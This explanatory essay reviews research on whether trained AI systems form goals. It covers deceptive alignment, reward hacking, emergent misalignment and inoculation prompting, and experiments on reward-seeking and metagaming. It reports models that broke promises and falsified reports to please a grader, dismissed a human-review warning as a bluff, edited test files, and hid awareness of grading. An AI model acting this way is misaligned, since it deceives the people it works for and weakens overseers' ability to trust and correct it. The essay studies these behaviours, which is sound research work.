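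Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect proxies. Pursuing a proxy saves computation, since the system doesn't have to work out each time how an action affects the base objective. Proxies may also develop first. For example, a robot has little use for knowing that sweeping leads to clean floors until it has learned how its movements lead to sweeping.

More training should remove many proxy goals, but it might instead produce a system that serves the training objective only to protect a different goal from further training. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this *deceptive alignment*. Imagine an agent that wants to reach corner B but is rewarded in training for reaching corner A. It will play five rounds, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first round, training will change its goal to A, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training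 rounds, it will keep its goal and can go to B in the other three. An agent that understood this and cared about all five rounds would go to A until training ended.

Deceptive alignment requires a model to have a goal that extends beyond the next update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Models can gain that understanding more easily now than in 2019, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal about how developers train them. It is harder to establish whether a given model has a goal that lasts across updates. The 2019 argument shows that deceptive alignment is coherent, but not how often training would produce it. The CoinRun agent isn't evidence either way, because goal misgeneralization doesn't require a learned optimizer, as Langosco and colleagues point out.

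### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offered a way to compare such possibilities in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Their unit is a cognitive pattern, meaning any computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. A pattern is fit to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. ("Fitness" here has nothing to do with offspring.)

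They draw the process as a causal graph. For a coding system, its actions affect how many tests its program passes and how highly a reward model rates the answer. Those two results determine the reward, the reward determines which patterns gain influence over the deployed system, and that influence affects what happens in the world afterwards. To judge a motivation, one finds its target on the graph and asks whether pursuing that target would also increase the motivation's influence. Three families do as well as possible:

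| Family | What it pursues | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward | Continues to do whatever gets rewarded or keeps it in use |
| Schemers | Something that influence in deployment makes possible, such as long-term power | Tries to gain power |
| Kludges | A mixture of narrower targets, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Depends on the mixture |

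The best-known fitness-seekers are systems engaged in *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions according to beliefs about what the grader or reward process will reward.

The motivation developers intend is often less fit than any of these. For example, if one test in ten is wrong, a system that wants to write correct code passes only nine, so it scores lower than a system that wants to pass tests, which passes all ten.

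Training may still produce the intended motivation. All three families in the table behave equally well in training, so other influences must determine which one emerges, and real training usually stops well short of the best possible behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris group these other influences as priors, by loose analogy with Bayesian reasoning. If a motivation starts out 20 times as likely as its rival, and selection favours the rival by 5 to 1, the first motivation is still 4 times as likely at the end.

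Current language models get a strong prior from learning to imitate human text, and many never try some of the tricks that training would have rewarded. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, since one goal covers every situation. Schemers might be common because many different long-term goals lead to scheming. One consideration against schemers is that they have to reason from a distant goal to getting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, suggests that a schemer's unused reasoning about when to stop seeking fitness might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. These considerations are plausible, but nobody has good numbers for them.

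The follow-up also widened the first family to include systems that care about the reward for a single action, or about being deployed even at the cost of reward. The distinction matters because developers also test their models and retrain the ones that misbehave. A system that seeks immediate reward might reveal itself by doing something harmful when a test offers high reward for it. A system that seeks deployment would have a reason to behave well, so testing could remove the reward-seeking system and leave the deployment-seeking one.

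Mallen has since said that the original account should have put more emphasis on what it leaves out. An AI system's motivations could come mainly from its own reflection, or from ideas passed between copies of the system, much as culture shapes what people want. According to the original account, the model would also be of little help if each update depended heavily on the results of earlier ones. Brown and Young's agents were small, but their preferences did depend on the order of training, which is a reason to take that limitation seriously.

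### Same reward, different dispositions

If training favours wanting to pass tests over wanting to follow instructions, developers can correct the tests. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, which means changing the instructions to ask for the behaviour that training rewards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The loss function and the training answers were the same in both cases.

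The likely explanation is that the instruction leaves less to learn. Suppose the model would otherwise begin an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01. Its cross-entropy loss on that choice is 4.6, and training pushes its output towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.99, the loss and the push both fall to 0.01. Training should then do little to make the model speak Spanish in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found supporting evidence in four other settings, where instructions that brought out an unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it. But developers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent, and in some cases the inoculated models became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

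The method became important because training a model to behave badly in one way can make it behave badly in others. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes also praise Nazis or give dangerous advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect after *reward hacking*, getting reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed. They gave a model information about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through made-up documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the model learned to hack and then did badly on every test of misalignment, including tests for sabotage and cooperating with malicious people. Preventing the hacking, making safety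 training more varied, and inoculation prompting all helped.

The inoculation result is the most informative about goals. If a model hacks because its instructions permit it, rewarding the same actions can strengthen its tendency to follow instructions rather than its willingness to cheat.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with openly available models and got mixed results. The models reliably learned to hack in most settings, but even the most misaligned runs had overall misalignment scores of only about 4 to 15%. One model scored 12.8% mostly because of a single test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. The researchers then trained a model six times with the same reward but different instructions about hacking. It learned to hack every time, soonest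 when the instructions asked for it, but the effect on wider misalignment was unclear.

Inoculation doesn't always stop the hacking itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked at average rates of 23 to 45%, with large differences between runs.

Even a successful inoculation may only make the behaviour depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of ordinary answers and 90 innocuous ones that matched Hitler's biography and shared an unusual format. When they asked its name in that format, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But including the instruction when asking the question raised the rate to nearly 100%, and models told never to adopt unexpected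 characters also said they were Hitler at substantial rates.

The problem was smaller when training used the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does. In an experiment with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, repeating the training instruction led to misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time when the model had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% of the time when another model had written them.

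### Bundles of habits

Some researchers think training mostly produces context-dependent habits that shouldn't be called goals. The Hitler experiment fits this view. So does an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, who trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisoned fish dishes. The model showed no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

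Yudelson and Ivanov's own experiment is the best evidence for it. They trained two large models on a wide variety of hackable coding tasks without telling them about the hacks beforehand. The models became frequent reward hackers but scored close to zero on tests of broader misalignment. Midway through training, the researchers told one model that hacking was "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Its reward fell briefly and then recovered, and still no wider misalignment appeared.

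The models did well on tasks similar to their training but often gave up after one attempt on other tasks, whereas a general drive for reward should have helped them wherever there was reward to gain. In one test, they could have found an easily exploited reward function by looking through the files. They rarely looked, although the attack usually worked when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and only a slight inclination to use them. The researchers acknowledge that nearly all the tasks involved software and that longer or better training might have produced something more general.

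Mallen and Shlegeris argue against expecting only habits. If a system trains on 100 kinds of task, training strengthens a pattern that works on all of them more often than a trick that works on only one. Training also favours the general pattern when the system meets a new task for which it has no trick but can work out what will be rewarded. However, they add that developers may use so few kinds of reward that one narrow motivation for each would be enough.

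Brown and Young's agents also chose between objects more consistently than agents with unrelated habits would. Suppose each object has a single score, and the difference between two scores determines how often an agent picks one object over the other. An agent that picks crosses over rings 73% of the time, and rings over diamonds 73% of the time, should then pick crosses over diamonds about 88% of the time. Such scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting them, although training had never offered the agents a choice between two rewarded objects. This is good evidence for as-if goals but weaker evidence for pursued goals, because an agent that simply moved toward whichever shape activated it most would be just as consistent.

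The habit view can also become empty. Mallen and Shlegeris note that any behaviour can be described as a collection of motivations that each apply in one context, much as one can find a loss that a brick minimizes. The view is useful when it predicts where a behaviour will stop, as it does for Yudelson and Ivanov's models. It is less useful for the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. They could send the network to a place they chose by editing its record of where the cheese was, which is hard to explain as a fixed response to each maze. Yet the network also tended to go to the top-right corner, so one training run can produce something like a goal and something like a habit in the same system.

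## Do AI systems trained on reward come to pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce systems that try to maximize their reward, though textbooks often describe reinforcement learners that way. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A rubbish-collecting robot would be one if it would rather press its own reward button than put rubbish in the bin. AI systems that did try to maximize reward might neglect their work whenever they found an easier way to get the reward signal, like the rats that starved while stimulating their own brains.

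Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot is trained to put cans in a bin, the computations it runs while picking up a can are mostly about the can, the bin and its own arm. If the robot later learns that a button delivers reward, it knows how to get reward, but nothing has made it want reward. One objection is that a thought like "binning this can will bring reward" could arise early and grow stronger. Turner replies that if the room had blue walls, one could equally ask why the robot doesn't come to care about blue walls.

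Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want it, contrary to a common objection, because natural selection favoured reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if a system is rewarded for reaching a coin that is always on the right, training also selects for going right.

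Mathematicians have also proved that some algorithms eventually find the policy that receives the most reward. But these proofs apply only if the learner keeps trying every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner says that if the proofs applied to people, people's learning algorithms could force them to become drug addicts.

A robot that already cares about tidiness has a reason to avoid the button, since it could foresee that pressing it would strengthen button-pressing until it no longer cared about rubbish. The robot can foresee this only if it understands the button before first pressing it, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until it does.

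Turner accepted that reward can become a goal. He thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected AI systems to value it, but only as a secondary motive. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it earned, as in the example of the fork and the coin, without learning a model of the world to plan with. The essay also left open what happens when training starts from a language model.

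### Planners and learned learners

Some systems do search for reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is rewarded in training for winning, and it chooses moves by looking ahead for positions with a high estimated chance of winning. Turner's restriction excludes AlphaZero. AlphaZero also shows that a system can optimize reward without pursuing the reward signal itself, because it searches over board positions, which don't include the computer that records the result.

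The writer Gwern Branwen made the more serious objection that a model-free method can train a network that contains its own learning algorithm. Suppose the left of two slot machines pays out more often, but the machines occasionally swap places. A network with no memory learns to choose the left machine, and after a swap it keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its weights. A network like Jane Wang's model of the prefrontal cortex, which keeps track of its recent choices and rewards, can learn to switch machines after a few failures, and it still does so once its weights are frozen.

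Suppose the better machine pays out 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the network starts 99% sure that no swap has happened. Each failure is four times as likely if there has been a swap, so the odds of a swap rise from 1:99 to 64:99 after three failures and 256:99 after four. A network that tracked these odds would switch machines after the fourth failure.

Such a network shows that a policy can optimize reward even when the method that trained it doesn't plan. It doesn't show that most training has this effect, since the swaps make it useful for the network to keep track of reward. Keeping track of reward wouldn't help an agent whose coin is always on the right.

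Language models don't usually see their rewards during a task, but they can often infer what will earn reward, for example from the tests that a program has to pass. Their beliefs about the grader, meaning whatever scores their work, could then guide their choices as past payouts guide the slot-machine network's.

### Gaming a test without wanting reward

Language models now exploit flawed tests often enough that people have asked Turner whether he was wrong. He replies that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner's essay was about reward optimization, and nearly all known cases are specification gaming.

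Reward hacking also differs from reward-seeking. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, with no beliefs about a grader, while a reward-seeker might write honest code as long as it believes the grader rewards honest code.

A model may write "to get higher reward, I should do this" in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering, without valuing reward itself. Turner points out that it could instead be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI systems, or treating reward as a means to something else.

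In 2022 Turner expected a learner to acquire other goals before it knew anything about reward. But a language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that want it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably prefers reward to the task and tampers with the reward signal to get it. He cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model toward editing its own reward function, which it did in far fewer than 1% of trials.

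### Telling a model about its grader

The simplest way to test for reward-seeking is to mention a grader in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes such a test on checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training. For example, the prompt might ask for an even number but also contain a stray field indicating that an odd number would earn reward. The model followed this hint more often by the end of the part of training that develops capabilities than it had earlier. This didn't happen when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so the model wasn't just obeying any stray text.

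The late checkpoint could decode the hint even when it was written in a notoriously unreadable programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so was misaligned and unwanted. When warned that a person would review such answers, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

But a model may suspect that the grader in the prompt is a trap. In one case, the model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward loyalty to users. Someone who saw only the answer would have concluded that the model wasn't seeking reward.

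### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed through training instead of through the prompt. It trained them on thousands of made-up news articles, memos and academic papers, a method called synthetic document finetuning. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer, but not how AI models respond, because a model might have imitated the response it read about.

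Suppose a model learns from documents that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and starts using them more. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. An early version of the experiment failed because of this ambiguity. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

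The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. They taught one copy of a model that the grader *G* prefers some feature *f* while another party *D*, such as users or the developer, prefers the opposite. They taught a second copy the reverse and gave both copies the same tasks. The grader gap is

*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*),

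where *R* is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature. If comprehensions appear in 90% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. A model that used more comprehensions just because it had read so much about them would use them in both copies, which leaves the gap at zero.

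Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, so the researchers often used log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), instead. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both about ten points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the second multiplies them by 11.

### Four checkpoints of one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They tested three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting them stop the program. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European regulations. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of the three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference.

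Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, no matter which party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though they would probably have widened too if later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better. The increase in the grader's favour was clearest on short Python tasks and on a test about breaking a promise, but two of the four main evaluations gave mixed results.

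A model gives up nothing when it chooses between quotation marks, so a large gap could mean only that it uses the grader's preference to break ties, not that it would sacrifice anything to satisfy the grader. The experiments on honesty are more informative.

In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs.

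| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A similar pattern appeared in a test of whether the model would falsify regulatory reports. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the unit tests would fail if it stopped, and decided to make the promise and break it.

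Learning that the grader rewards completion didn't make the late checkpoint dishonest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished, so someone who tested only the copy that read those documents would have thought it honest.

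### Models with known dispositions

To check that the method measures whom a model is trying to please, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the party it had learned to please. The version trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points on comprehensions. Results were less clear for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured graders on three other evaluations. The original model already leaned toward graders, and the training moved it toward users but did not always reverse that preference.

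Redwood Research supplied two more models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. On comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points before the training and 15 after. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a habit of doing so can't explain why these models became more responsive to a grader's preferences in Python.

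Yudelson and Ivanov's reward hackers, by contrast, showed little sign of a general drive for reward. How much reward-seeking accompanies hacking evidently depends on the model and how it learned to hack. The measurements also differ, since a model in the style experiments only has to remember what the grader likes, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to search for a way to earn more reward.

### How far the result goes

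The o3 checkpoints came from a single training run. The released model also had safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe it. The measurement involves finetuning the model, which may have had side effects that went undetected, because Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated tasks. But such effects would explain the main trend only if they were larger in later checkpoints and specific to the grader.

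A small gap is hard to interpret because it might just mean that the method failed. Models that could state the implanted facts when asked didn't always recall them during a task, especially a complicated one. More capable models might also recognize that someone has altered their beliefs.

Chance variation between finetuning runs is probably a minor problem. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers repeated one setting five times, and the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more.

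### Reasoning about oversight

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied chains of thought from the same o3 training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes, as when someone playing a character in a game considers what the game master wants. Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model could think about its grader and then ignore the grader's preferences.

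Over capabilities training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model never said this on capabilities tests, but broader metagaming increased on both kinds of test. On the test about falsifying reports, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase.

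Safety training had uneven effects. On the reports test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. But metagaming barely changed on an impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on a test of deliberate underperformance. Even where metagaming fell sharply, the model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may just have stopped writing about oversight. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which. In samples of ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns, though the two samples involved different models.

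Other companies' models show related behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case from early in training in which a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model considered whether the grader's clock was set to an earlier date instead of asking what the user meant. Anthropic says this implies that the model, at that stage, prioritised appearing to succeed over succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear examples of this in the finished model, which also misbehaved less than earlier models.

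Models' awareness of graders doesn't always appear in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues mention that a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this hidden awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading. They also describe how Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, so training should strengthen it. According to a summary of the Fable 5 system card by Digital Applied (2026), hidden awareness of grading appeared in about 24% of training episodes in easily exploited coding environments, but about 3% of the time in deployment. It mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code.

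The evaluation organization METR concluded in August 2026 that a large group of misbehaving OpenAI agents seemed to have the main goal of finding out how they were being scored.

### When should reward-seeking emerge?

*Physics of RL* offers a mathematical model of why reward-seeking might spread during training. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which an AI system reasons about reward, *a* the success rate of those attempts, and *b* the success rate of the rest. The model resembles an equation from evolutionary theory,

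d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*),

in which the more successful type of attempt becomes more common. Suppose *p* starts at 1%, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If the success rates stayed fixed, reasoning about reward would reach half of all attempts after about 23 units of time.

But practice also improves the success rates, and at first 99% of the practice goes to attempts that don't involve thinking about reward. If *b* catches up with *a* early on, reward-seeking stops spreading while it is still rare. Variety in the training tasks makes this less likely, as Mallen and Shlegeris also argued, because a general strategy gets practice on every task. In simulations, enough variety let reward-seeking win even when it started very rare, though the rarer it was, the more kinds of task were needed.

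The prediction assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage at the start and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI system that is thinking about reward. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because nobody varied the range of training tasks. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* presents another theoretical model, in which the strategies a system happens to try first can determine what it ends up learning.

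In a discussion of *Physics of RL*, Byrnes distinguished reward-seeking from bad outcomes. An AI health coach, for example, might be rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It could seize control of its reward signal, or leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise. Forcing the user to exercise would be terrible even if the coach cared only about those three measures and never thought about reward.

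### An end or a means?

The evidence supports Turner's account of the mechanism better than his expectation that reward would remain a secondary motive. If reinforcement learning produced reward optimizers by definition, the early o3 checkpoint should have been one too, but its beliefs about the grader had only a modest effect on whether it kept its promise. In the late checkpoint, such beliefs determined the outcome in most cases. One would expect this change if training gradually strengthened thoughts about reward that the model already had, as Turner now thinks it can.

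Turner's critics were right that model-free training can produce a system whose choices depend on its beliefs about what will earn reward. But none of the checkpoints in the belief experiment tampered with a reward signal, so his narrower prediction still stands. The distinction may matter less to a developer than it seems, because a model that breaks a promise when a grader rewards finished tasks is already putting the grader ahead of the developer, whether or not it would ever tamper with the reward signal.

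It is also unclear why the late checkpoint follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that training doesn't change some other goal, like the agent that went to corner A until training ended. Either motive would produce a large grader gap. One participant in the discussion of the number-choosing test argued that a model protecting a long-term goal would be unlikely to reveal itself by taking such an obvious hint. The researcher who posted the test replied that a model might correctly judge that taking the hint wouldn't lead to retraining that would remove its goal.

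Researchers at Apollo have suggested a way to test whether a model wants a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to other goals. One could teach two copies of the model different things about the grader's power over the model's future, rather than about what the grader likes. A model that wants approval for its own sake should try to please the grader in both cases, while one that wants it as a means should lose interest once it believes that the grader can no longer affect its other goals.

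## Is training an AI more like evolution or like learning in one lifetime?

The models that broke promises to score well with a grader all came from a single training run. Many people predict what goals far more capable systems will pursue by reasoning from natural selection, the only process known to have produced human intelligence. Others think the way one person's brain learns from reward is a better guide.

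### The argument from evolution

The best-known recent version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by one simple measure, how well they passed on their genes.
2. The people who resulted want other things, such as tasty food, friendship and beauty.
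3. This happened for a general reason. A process that adjusts a mind blindly, according to how it behaves, keeps whatever inner mechanism is easiest to find and works at the time.
4. AI training is a process of this kind.
5. Such mechanisms stop serving the original measure once a mind is clever enough to create new options for itself.

If all five are true, a powerful AI will probably pursue something its developers didn't intend, even if it behaved well throughout training.

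*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, defends the third premise. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would need to understand winter, eating and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter long before any of them had a brain capable of this, so selection kept an instinct for hiding nuts instead. The instinct is crude, and a few studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of what they hide.

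For a chatbot, the two candidate goals might be "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the training data fit both equally well, and that chatbots' tendency to flatter people shows that training has favoured the second. On the fifth premise, Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a liking for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos, which widened a small mismatch between what people liked and what was healthy into a large one.

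The conclusion in the book's title is stronger and needs a further premise. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims. The first is that people regularly trade fitness off against other values. The second, which is more controversial, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. Someone could accept both claims and still expect a good future if they think an AI's goals will be much closer to the intended ones than human goals are to fitness.

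### Did evolution have a single measure?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects to the first premise. He says fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself what selection favours.

Suppose a breeder has 100 moths: 36 light ones with two copies of a light gene variant, 16 dark ones with two copies of a dark variant, and 48 intermediate ones with one copy of each. She likes light moths, so she breeds all 36 light ones, 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the dark ones. The moths that breed carry 108 of the 120 copies of the light variant (90%) and 52 of the 80 copies of the dark variant (65%). The light variant is therefore fitter, but the breeder was selecting for lightness, and the difference in fitness only measures how strongly she did so. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading, arguing that fitness can be understood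 as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions of fitness, which explains why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

The traits that selection favours also change, sometimes to their opposites. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote can spread by killing their rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that don't. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and once it disappears, bacteria that make the poison can spread again. By contrast, the objective used to train an image classifier stays the same throughout. Sotala concludes that people mostly still want what selection favoured in them, including sex, children and their children's safety. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI's goals would also last as it became more capable.

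The breeder's preference comes first and determines which of her moths leave offspring. In the wild, by contrast, a colour was favoured only because it helped moths survive and leave more offspring. Dark moths spread when soot blackened the trees, and light ones recovered when the air became cleaner. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against itself, the objective is always to win, but a trick that beats weak opponents stops working once they learn to counter it.

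This seems a good enough defence of the first premise. Sotala's objection is a stronger argument against the idea that evolution failed badly. People do poorly if the standard is "leave as many descendants as possible" and well if it is "care for your children", and both standards fit the same evolutionary history.

### Selection adjusts genomes

Gradient descent changes a trained network directly, whereas natural selection changes only genomes, which shape brains that then learn for themselves. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In that time, selection makes one small change to the population's mix of genes.

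Pope therefore denies that human history is a case of a system trained in one environment and then used in another. A child born today starts learning in a world that already has ice cream, and eating it triggers her reward circuits. Ancestral and modern people are more like two separate training runs. The agent that ran past the coin, by contrast, had finished training before it was put in a new situation. According to a summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, evolution also couldn't select against wanting ice cream, because our ancestors had none, whereas developers can penalize an AI for behaviour they don't want.

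The reward circuits did come from the earlier environment, though. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who gives early humans taste receptors and innate drives that suit their surroundings, and leaves the rest to learning. Her design is sensible, but she would be surprised to find people satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Ev stands for the programmers and a human lifetime for a training run, so by analogy, people who write a reward function may not foresee what a capable learner will do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, warning that even a reward that measured exactly what the developers wanted could produce an AI that pursued a different goal.

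Pope also attributes the burst of technology on which the fifth premise depends to human culture. In most species, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, but culture let humans pass some of it on. If only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning is passed on, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI development doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect a sudden jump from the same cause. He accepts that AI systems could speed up progress in other ways, such as by doing AI research, but thinks developers could study the effects as they went.

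One reader of Pope's essay asked whether long chains of thought now resemble a lifetime of learning inside each step of training. Another replied that they don't, because training can adjust a model in response to the reasoning itself, and the model starts each problem with what it has already learned. Evolution, by contrast, can't pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes.

### Who designs the learning algorithm?

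Byrnes made a different objection in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as people can). He took the evolutionary picture to assume that an automatic search finds the AI's algorithm, that the search does most of the design work, and that the finished algorithm is intelligent without the search still running, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution.

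Byrnes expected that AGI would not fit all three. Automatic search is a good way to make programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms need a lot of compute to run but rest on fairly simple principles, so people can design them directly. Byrnes prefers a comparison in which engineers take the place of evolution, their code corresponds to the genome, training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained system to an adult.

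Language models fit this comparison only partly. People wrote the code for the network and its training, but training determines most of what the network does, and the network can then answer difficult questions with its weights fixed. Byrnes thought a person who stopped learning would be like someone with amnesia, and he expected AGI to need continual learning too. So far, the most capable models have depended on it less than he expected. Jane Wang's network, which acquired its own way of learning, is even closer to the way evolution produced a brain. Byrnes thought giving an AI the right goals would be very difficult under either comparison, so he didn't offer his as reassurance.

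### Does knowing the objective help?

Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they didn't vary in how much they valued it, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about honesty, kindness and what people want before anyone trains it with rewards. One cause of the gap between fitness and human goals is therefore absent for language models.

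Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can understand a value without holding it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, they point out that a system doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. This is right, but understanding still matters, because training can only strengthen thoughts that a model is able to have. Understanding doesn't favour good values in particular, since the same reading also teaches a model about graders and rewards, and the late o3 checkpoint evidently used that knowledge.

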